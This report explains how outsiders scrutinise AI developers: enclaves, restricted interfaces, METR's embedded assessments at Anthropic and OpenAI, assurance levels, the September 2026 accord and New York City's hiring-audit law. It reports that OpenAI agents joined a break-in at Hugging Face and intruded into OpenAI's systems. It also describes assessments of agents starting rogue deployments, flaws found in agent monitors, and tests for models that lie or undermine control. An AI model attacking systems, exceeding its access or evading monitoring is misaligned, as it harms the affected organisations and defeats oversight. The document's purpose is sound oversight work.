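A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory, so even the machine's operator can't read it. The developer puts in the model and the evaluator puts in the test questions, and neither can see what the other put in. Both approve the code before it runs, and the enclave then produces a signed certificate of which code it ran.

Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute rehearsed this kind of test with GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of biology questions. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the test took less than two hours after setup. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes the first test in which both sides had real secrets. Evaluators ran private questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without Google seeing the questions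 or the evaluators seeing the model's weights.

Enclaves guard against falsified answers, because a developer can't substitute a response without changing the approved code. The certificate alone doesn't show that customers use the model that was tested. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that users must still trust the cloud provider to protect the hardware from physical attack. The Gemini test ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators had to trust the company they were testing to provide that protection.

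*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that developers can run a finished model in an enclave fairly easily, but that training one there requires larger changes to their systems and makes faults harder to fix. Large models also run on many chips, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) cautions that a trusted result from one chip may not give an auditor enough information.

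#### Restricted interfaces

A developer can keep the model on its own servers and let auditors request internal values over the internet. An interface that returned the activations of one hidden layer would have been enough to achieve most of the gain in lie detection.

The developer has to build and maintain the interface, and it's hard to know which values are safe to release. Charnock and colleagues point out that output probabilities alone can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. Other combinations of values might let an auditor reconstruct some of the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting developers object to a specific request and have someone else decide.

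Interfaces that run an auditor's own code need particular care. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), an AI auditor sent code to a tool that could query a medical model but was meant to reveal nothing else. The researchers blocked several programming commands and removed details from the error messages, but they still described the tool as a guard and "not a security boundary".

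#### Queries run by the vendor

In the most restrictive arrangement, the auditor receives a mock model and mock data, writes tests that work on them, and sends the tests to the vendor. The vendor runs them on the real system and returns the results.

Having the vendor run the auditor's tests exposes very little, and the auditor can still design complicated tests. But each follow-up question requires another exchange with the vendor, which also sees the tests in advance and could prepare for them or alter the results. The second task in Goyal and colleagues' experiment shows how hard it would be to detect false results from outputs alone. The auditor should have a witness present or ask the vendor to run the tests in an enclave.

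#### Safeguards for any of these methods

Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers log what evaluators do, set accounts to expire automatically, and give evaluators only the access their task needs. Evaluators should agree to undergo security checks and to destroy data afterwards. These measures cost little compared with an enclave, and they address the risk that an old password or forgotten account could lead to a leak, even when the access itself is harmless.

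### Which requests are justified for which question

| What the buyer or authority wants to know | Justified request | Request that is hard to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Does the finished product answer correctly? | Black-box tests on the buyer's own questions | Any internals |
| Does it treat two groups differently? | Permission to run thousands of queries, at a reduced price if possible | Weights |
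| Are the test results genuine? | A witness, an enclave or a run under the auditor's control | More outputs that the vendor alone produces |
| Does the model lie or hide an objective? | For a specialist auditor: extra prompting controls, information about training, and one or more hidden layers | A copy of the model |
| Could it help with weapons or cyberattacks? | For a specialist evaluator: a version without safeguards, fine-tuning and at least 20 business days | A public release of the results in full |

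Most buyers need only the first three rows. A city can't make use of access to a model's hidden layers, but it can ask whether a specialist has examined the underlying model and what access they had. A report of "we found no deception" is weak evidence if the auditor had a chat window for three days, and stronger if they had the training data and a month.

When a vendor refuses access to a model's internals, an auditor can accept more queries and more time instead. This is a good trade for a fairness audit, but for lie detection it makes up for only part of the missing access on most models. An auditor who suspects falsified answers should refuse the trade, because in the experiment no number of extra yes-or-no answers helped.

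## Case reports: outside assessors inside AI companies

Since 2025 several developers have let outsiders read internal documents, question staff and study models that customers cannot use. Most of the published results come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR's standard policy is to take no payment from companies for independent assessments, though it accepts free use of their models. Its other funding includes about $71 million in commitments that it announced in August 2026.

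### Three assessments on the same points

Three METR reports show how much the terms can vary. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk that AI agents working inside four companies could escape human control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic is improving its models than it used to.

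| | Frontier Risk Report | Hugging Face investigation | Anthropic's research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Period of work | 16 February to 16 March | Six days in July and August | 12 August to 29 October |
| What METR saw | The most capable internal models, their unedited reasoning, and facts about how staff used and monitored them | About 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages and files; nine researchers answered questions | Data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use; about 15 employees gave interviews |
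| Who set the questions | METR designed the exercise | Seven agreed questions, over dates that OpenAI set | Part of the work was a review of Anthropic's own risk report |
| Who could redact | Each company, for its own non-public information | OpenAI, for anything non-public except the scope and terms | Anthropic, for anything non-public |
| Payment | METR's standard policy is to take none | None, but about $400,000 of free model use | None, but free model use |

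METR wrote and published all three. The details of the Anthropic visit come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), which reports that METR had about two and a half full-time people there.

#### Four companies and a silent exit

For the Frontier Risk Report, METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote a public version that did not require their approval. This was an improvement, because METR had previously needed company approval for some of its evaluation reports. The companies saw a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits in response.

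In return, METR let any company leave the exercise silently, for any reason, until the company had approved the release of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew, much as doctors couldn't tell how many antidepressant trials had gone unpublished.

METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly resistant to the companies' countermeasures.

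#### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when hundreds of its agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine what the agents had done. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood went to OpenAI's offices, at first for only two days.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. It had chosen them by searching for signs of the break-in, so they could omit anything the search terms missed. When the investigators noted that their data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler and broader search. The investigators checked this second set by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the transcript each came from. They concluded that the agents in their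 data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. An assessor can use this check whenever a company chooses the sample, if there is a separate set of records to compare it with.

The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each dataset. They also couldn't question the main model involved, but OpenAI said that it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

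Many transcripts were millions of tokens (word fragments) long. The problem was this volume, unlike in the Study 329 case, where GSK's remote desktop had slowed the readers down. The investigators had to use another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. It made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. More time might have solved this, but more access would not have.

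OpenAI limited the investigation's scope to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Fortune (2026) gave the period as 7 to 13 July, the dates of nearly all the transcripts. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. Goyal and colleagues describe the visit as the only external investigation of the breach. The investigators had no mandate to assess whether OpenAI had fixed the problem, which is probably what a customer would most want to know.

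The investigators quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word in their private report to OpenAI. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made changes. OpenAI published its own account on the same day. METR had not seen it in advance and did not vouch for it.

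#### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic writes risk reports in which it argues that its models pose little danger of catastrophe. METR has reviewed several of these reports. In this kind of review, the company makes its argument first, and the assessor checks whether the evidence supports it.

For the first review, METR read drafts with and without redactions and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked in the public version (METR, 2025). METR also reviewed an unredacted copy of a later report, which covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

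METR's review in May 2026 was more critical. Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to be much use in judging the risk. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests of the model.

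METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the non-public evidence its reviewers considered, including a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of an earlier report. The reviewers tried to mark each place where this evidence influenced their conclusions, so readers can see which conclusions require trust in METR.

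Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, shows why it helps to have someone read both the public and private versions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares them. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

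Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate but obscured how close that estimate was to its early-warning threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

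### How a statement about redactions helps readers

When an assessor has read everything but can publish only part of it, readers can't tell whether the missing part supports the conclusion. To address this, before starting work METR secures the right to say publicly whether the redacted material matters. At Anthropic, it could disclose whether the company had used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on what the company removed.

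METR did something similar for its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. Sato, one of its staff, listed the redactions, which covered details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. None had affected METR's conclusions, so readers could judge those conclusions from the published evidence without worrying much about what was removed.

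The Frontier Risk Report and the Hugging Face report each open with a statement that the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where noted in the text. For example, a bracketed note in the Hugging Face report marks where OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model.

The statement on Anthropic's research speed is much less reassuring. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

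Some of the figures remained. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of tests had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Readers can weigh those numbers but have to trust METR for much of the rest, and without the statement they would not have known how much.

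The European Ombudsman did something similar when she compared the redacted reports on Humira with the originals. She did this after their release, whereas an assessor can publish the statement with the report.

The first of the method's two weaknesses is that the assessor decides which redactions are important. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to the conclusions about risk, and did not flag some interesting supporting details that the companies removed.

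The statement also covers only the assessor's own reading of the evidence. METR wrote that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from it. Other specialists could check the work of the two teams that disagreed about Tamiflu, but nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check METR's reading of the redacted material.

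A buyer or authority that commissions an assessment can still copy the method at almost no cost. The contract should let the assessor publish, without the company's approval, the scope of the work, whether the company redacted anything, and whether any conclusion depends on the redacted material. Publishing this reveals no company secrets.

### The standing arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can cause harm inside the developer long before customers get it. Many risks also depend on how well the developer monitors its models, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone. Apollo has an interest in deeper access, but the Hugging Face break-in supports its argument,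 since most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not meant to release.

An embedded assessor works inside the company, with access close to an employee's. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised such access, and they later signed a White House accord on outside evaluation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describe what each company has done so far.

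| Term | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | METR, with SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Employee-like for METR | Depends on each assessor's task |
| Length | Ongoing for METR | Pilots, such as six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, but Transluce can't publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |
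| Redaction | Anthropic can require certain redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information |
| Payment | METR took none for its August to October assessment | Transluce takes none |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment and a workspace. However, Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models while assessing the company's research speed.

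Anthropic says it withholds some material from the public because attackers could use it or because it would reveal commercially sensitive facts about computing power and training.

Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic states in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. It also admits that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to fund them.

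#### Four agreements at OpenAI

OpenAI's four assessors have separate agreements, and their terms differ in ways that affect what the public will learn.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December 2026 reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to check its models for faults such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI will provide a selection of its tests, many records of past training and test runs, and a handful of models, at least one of which is for internal use only. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

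If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee, which has authority over the company, will also receive the unredacted findings, including results on internal models that the public can't read. The arrangement doesn't require the committee to act on them.

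Apollo is sending a team of six to OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control and whether OpenAI would notice if they did. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

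Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule has a sensible purpose, since a casual remark may be wrong. But employees often know about problems that nobody has written down, and OpenAI can keep such a problem out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo can still say publicly that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

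METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. OpenAI and METR agree on which run METR will study and what access it will have, and METR sets its own priorities within those limits. METR staff have already spent three weeks each at Anthropic and OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the systems that monitor AI agents, and found several at both companies.

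The fourth assessor, Goodfire, studies what happens inside models as they work. It will publish some results, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a buyer should not treat it as an independent check.

Mowshowitz welcomes the four agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. He is clearly right about at least one of them, because Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't finalised the details.

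### Testing agreements with government institutes

The best-known government testers are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which both began as AI Safety Institutes. In August 2024 the US institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. These agreements are voluntary, so the institutes, like METR, depend on the developers' consent.

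OpenAI described how this worked for its 2025 model o3 in reply to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group. OpenAI said it had worked with both institutes and with private testers including METR and Apollo, and had given assessors early checkpoints (versions saved during training) as well as the final release candidates. It says outside teams apply their own methods to a particular risk, such as a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

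OpenAI told the survey that it reports the results in its system cards "where possible and relevant". A buyer who reads about a government test in a system card is therefore reading the developer's summary, which may not mention how long the testers had, which risks they didn't have time to test, or what they asked for and didn't get. The buyer should look for a report by the institute itself, and give the test less weight if there isn't one.

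Government testers don't need to win the developer's next contract, and they may be able to use classified knowledge about weapons to design tests. But a confidential result that a government uses in its own decisions is of little use to a city buying a chatbot.

### Objections to assessors who work by invitation

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, while a bank can't remove its supervisor. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff for the job. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant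 with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

Most of this is correct, and it means that METR can report on Anthropic but can't make it do anything. METR's reports are still useful, and its record doesn't suggest that it writes whatever the company would like. METR has reported that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, that a warning threshold had plausibly been crossed, and that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence. But in each case METR thought the immediate danger was low. Nobody has yet seen how a company reacts when its invited assessor concludes that a model is too dangerous to keep using.

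A company that expelled its assessor after such a finding would at least attract attention if the public knew the assessor was there. Standing arrangements that both sides have announced provide this protection, but the silent exit in the Frontier Risk Report did not.

#### Who chooses the assessor

Companies choose which organizations to invite as assessors, and sometimes which individuals can take part. People can join Transluce's team only if OpenAI approves them, and OpenAI can screen them for security concerns, confidentiality concerns or conflicts of interest.

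Developers have good reason to screen people who will hold their secrets. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But a developer could also use screening to exclude its toughest critics. It could ease suspicion of this by letting the assessor publish how many people the developer rejected and on which of the permitted grounds.

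Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it. This rules out the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an evaluator who meets this standard can still want the company to invite them back.

#### Wanting to be invited back

METR acknowledged this pressure in the Frontier Risk Report, writing that its work relies on good relationships with companies and that this affected how readily it contested redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. During the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers knew that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders after an incident, and this influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

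METR replies that it stands by its conclusions in both reports. Its argument for restraint is also reasonable. Companies that can refuse access will do so if they expect gratuitous criticism, and then the public learns nothing. Readers can allow for this pressure by trusting what METR states without taking its omissions as reassurance. For example, a survey that METR calls too small probably was, but if METR doesn't criticise a company's monitoring, the monitoring may be good, or METR may have had a criticism that didn't meet its standard for inclusion.

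Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many outside auditors with less access but more independence. Authorities can use both. Outside auditors can test released products without an invitation, and if their results conflict with an embedded assessor's report, both sides will have to explain the difference.

Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations may achieve little if they have little influence on decisions about frontier models. It proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that assessors publicly confirm or refute them. Readers can then check whether a developer changed anything after an assessor refuted a claim.

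### What a buyer can take from these reports

All these assessments concern a developer, and none tested a customer's product. The Frontier Risk Report covers agents that AI companies use internally, so a city can't use it to check whether its permit chatbot quotes the right fee.

Such a report is most useful as a check on the developer's other documents, such as the system card, which a city usually has to take on trust. An outsider who has compared the developer's public claims with its private evidence can show the city whether the developer tends to present its evidence too favourably. METR's reviews of Anthropic contain two small examples, the miscounted survey answer and the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2". Neither concerns permits, but both are reasons to ask for exact figures.

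A city can ask every bidder which model its product runs on and whether an outsider has assessed that model's developer. Even a reseller can answer this, because the reports are public. The city should then read the terms of the assessment before the findings:

- which models it covered, and when
- who chose the questions and supplied the data
- what the assessor asked for and didn't get
- whether the assessor says that any conclusion depends on redacted material.

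The Frontier Risk Report, which METR published in May, covers models that companies had in February and March 2026. Developers replace their models often, so a city that signs a contract now may be buying a model that didn't exist then. The report still gives some information about how the developer supervises its systems, and that supervision may change more slowly than the models do.

Transluce's agreement not to publish results on internal models matters less to buyers than to the public, since buyers can only buy released models. But an internal model may later become a product, and buyers won't learn what Transluce found in it unless someone tests it again after release.

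Buyers should not use these reports to rank developers. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report, and the other assessments had different terms and covered different questions. A developer that has let METR criticise it in public may look worse than a competitor that has never let in an outside assessor. A city should therefore give points for having had an assessment with published terms, and use any criticism as a list of questions for the vendor. Giving points for favourable findings would reward the competitor.

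## Paid audits: standards, independence and compliance

An evaluation measures something about a product. For example, a specialist might ask a permit chatbot 300 questions and report six wrong answers. An audit also compares the evidence with a claim or a standard. The auditor needs criteria, evidence that another expert could check, and independence from the company, and must state how much confidence the conclusion deserves. An auditor of the same chatbot might start from the vendor's claim of "fewer than 5% wrong answers", choose the questions, confirm that the version tested is the one residents use, and report with moderate confidence that the claim is true.

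*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that American and European laws require audits of AI but often don't clearly define an audit. The criteria are the least developed part of an audit. Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria for frontier models that were detailed enough to audit against. Existing laws mostly require a developer to have a safety policy but specify little about its contents. An auditor may therefore have to judge a developer against its own promises, which are easy to meet if it promised very little. Auditors who issue management-system certificates do have detailed criteria, but these cover procedures, not error rates.

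### Four levels of assurance

Accountants already tell readers how far to rely on an audit by giving either "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. They acknowledge that their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What the auditor takes on trust | A claim it could support |
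|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model through an interface, with filters on or off; written statements from the company | Most of what the company says | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access; internal safety documents, samples of logs and training data; staff interviews | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | The auditor repeated the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its own release procedure |
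| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; any system, decision or relevant employee | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has carried out no secret training run above an agreed size |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several separate teams | Very little | The company kept to agreed limits on dangerous training, even if it tried to cheat |

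An AAL-1 auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents, but probably won't notice if staff ignore those documents. The paper acknowledges that some other professions would not call this an audit.

At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly and should be able to catch carelessness and selective reporting of good results. The auditor also confirms that the model being tested is the one customers use. Deliberate fraud could still get past an AAL-2 audit. An AAL-3 auditor would detect most concealment, and an AAL-4 auditor assumes the company will cheat if it can. The paper links AAL-4 to arms control, and suggests that the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with a safety agreement.

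The levels describe confidence in conclusions about a whole company, because an accurate audit of one product can still give a misleading picture of its developer. The company may run a riskier model internally, relax a filter the week after the audit, or protect its model weights badly even though its public service is secure. An audit limited to OpenAI's products would have missed the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

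Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the immediate minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was already achievable, and that AAL-2 would be achievable by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in it. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but guessed that with early investment AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

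The main obstacle at the higher levels is that an auditor can study everything the company provides and still not know what it left out. One proposed remedy is to account for all the company's computing power, so that a large secret training run would show up as missing hours. This would not detect someone carrying a model out of a data centre on a USB stick, which uses no noticeable amount of computing power.

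METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed had some features of AAL-2, such as staff interviews and internal data, but it was not an audit of Anthropic's safety practices.

An assurance level measures how thorough an audit was, not how safe the product is. An auditor could conclude, with high assurance, that a developer's safeguards are very poor, so a buyer can't judge safety from an advertised "AAL-2" without the auditor's conclusion. The date matters too, and the paper proposes that a conclusion lapse automatically when the company changes something the conclusion depends on.

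Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI developers, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and those organisations would gain work if the proposal succeeded. This is a reason to be careful with the timetable and the costs. It matters less for the levels, which mostly describe what an auditor did not check.

Few cities could spend $300,000 checking a permit chatbot, but a developer can pay for one audit and show the conclusions to every customer. The proposal leaves out companies that only build on other companies' models, so even a good AAL-2 report would not cover the integrator's filters or the city's documents. The city would still need to test the chatbot with its own 300 questions.

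### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an AI safety accord with President Trump. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), give their oversight staff enough authority, bring in outside assessors, and have an independent board committee review progress. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce these commitments.

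The phrase "morally binding" was Trump's. He also said that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The companies compete, so they have some motive to expose a rival that breaks its word, but a company that is behind schedule itself also has a motive to keep quiet.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a timetable after meeting the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has promised:

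| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | A team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | A contract with an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | A public plan, with dates, for building technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Basic company standards that those safeguards must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | If possible, a compliance review by an independent board committee |

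All of it remains voluntary, and the last item is only an aim. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models don't access computer systems "in unexpected ways". That would cover something like the Hugging Face break-in, but not obviously a chatbot that gives people dangerous medical advice.

The companies must hire an auditor by 31 December, but there is no deadline for the auditor to finish. The timetable also doesn't specify what the auditor must examine, what qualifications the auditor needs, or whether anyone outside the company will read the report. As far as the published terms show, a company would meet the December commitment even if it signed a contract on 30 December with the firm that designed its safety controls, limited the work to one product, and received a private report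 in 2028.

The audit deadlines may still help. American sponsors posted many of their clinical trial results just before the legal deadline, even though the FDA had fined nobody. But sponsors had to post results by that deadline, while the audit deadlines only require hiring an auditor.

#### What auditors say about the accord

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' computer security and sells AI audits. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both comply with the accord even if their audits differed greatly in quality, and a customer could not tell which audit was better. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial ties before they start an audit, use defined criteria, and have someone else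 review the quality of their work.

Another professional auditor similarly argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that rules would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them with poor work.

Both writers would profit from such rules, since established firms can meet them more easily than newcomers. But their complaint about missing definitions is easy to check, and the December timetable does not resolve it. Good evidence from factory inspections in India also supports the argument about undercutting.

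Desai points to a product that buyers may soon encounter, now offered by the American accountants' professional body and a company called AIUC. It combines a standard examination of a firm's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Quarterly tests suit software that changes often, but a buyer should still ask which agent the testers examined and what counted as a failure.

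From January, anyone negotiating with one of the six companies, or with a reseller of their models, can ask who the auditor is, what the contract covers, when the work will end and whether customers will see the conclusions. A company that can't name its auditor by then has missed its deadline. Buyers can ask these questions without waiting for the White House to fill the gaps.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

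Since July 2023, New York City has required annual bias audits of automated tools that employers use to select people for jobs or promotions. Under Local Law 144, the employer must use an independent auditor, publish the results, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the city as the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

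The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and racial group by dividing the group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. Suppose a tool recommends 120 of 400 men (30%) and 72 of 300 women (24%). The ratio for women is 24/30, or 0.8.

This calculation is clear and cheap, and needs no access to the tool's code. But the required audit does not cover age or disability, and the ratio doesn't show whether the tool finds good employees. A tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1 for every group. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. City rules specify which figures to report and what data to use, but as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out, they largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what other evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

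#### Why few audits do not prove many violations

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%). *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites a separate count that found only 19 audits published in the law's first six months.

The students found no audit for about 95% of employers, but these figures don't show how many broke the law. An employer breaks the publication rule only if it uses a covered tool and has published nothing. Some employers without an audit on their website may not use such a tool. Others may use one and believe that the law doesn't apply, perhaps because a manager makes the final choice. Others may have published an audit where the students didn't find it.

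The researchers could not calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many of the 391 employers used covered tools. The 18 reports would mean 60% compliance if 30 employers used such tools, but only 9% if 200 did. Nobody outside the companies knows the number, because employers have what *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* calls "unfettered discretion" to decide whether the law covers them.

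The city could solve most of this with a short form on which every large employer states whether it uses a hiring tool and, if it thinks the tool is exempt, why. An employer that stays silent can later claim that the law didn't apply, which is harder to do after signing a false statement. A buyer can do the same in a tender by rejecting blank answers to safety questions and asking for a signed "not applicable" with a reason.

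#### What the state found when it checked

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's checks on employers.

The city's consumer and worker protection department had examined 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a company's blog post. These companies may not be typical of the city's employers, but the state auditors' finding is much better evidence of violations than the students' count, because the auditors examined particular companies instead of inferring violations from an absence.

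The department had received only two complaints in two years, as one would expect when applicants have to spot violations themselves. People rarely know why they didn't get an interview, and if the employer never sent a notice, they may not know that software was involved. Consumer Reports, which took part in the 2024 study, concluded in *New Research* that job seekers could not be expected to find or use the published documents.

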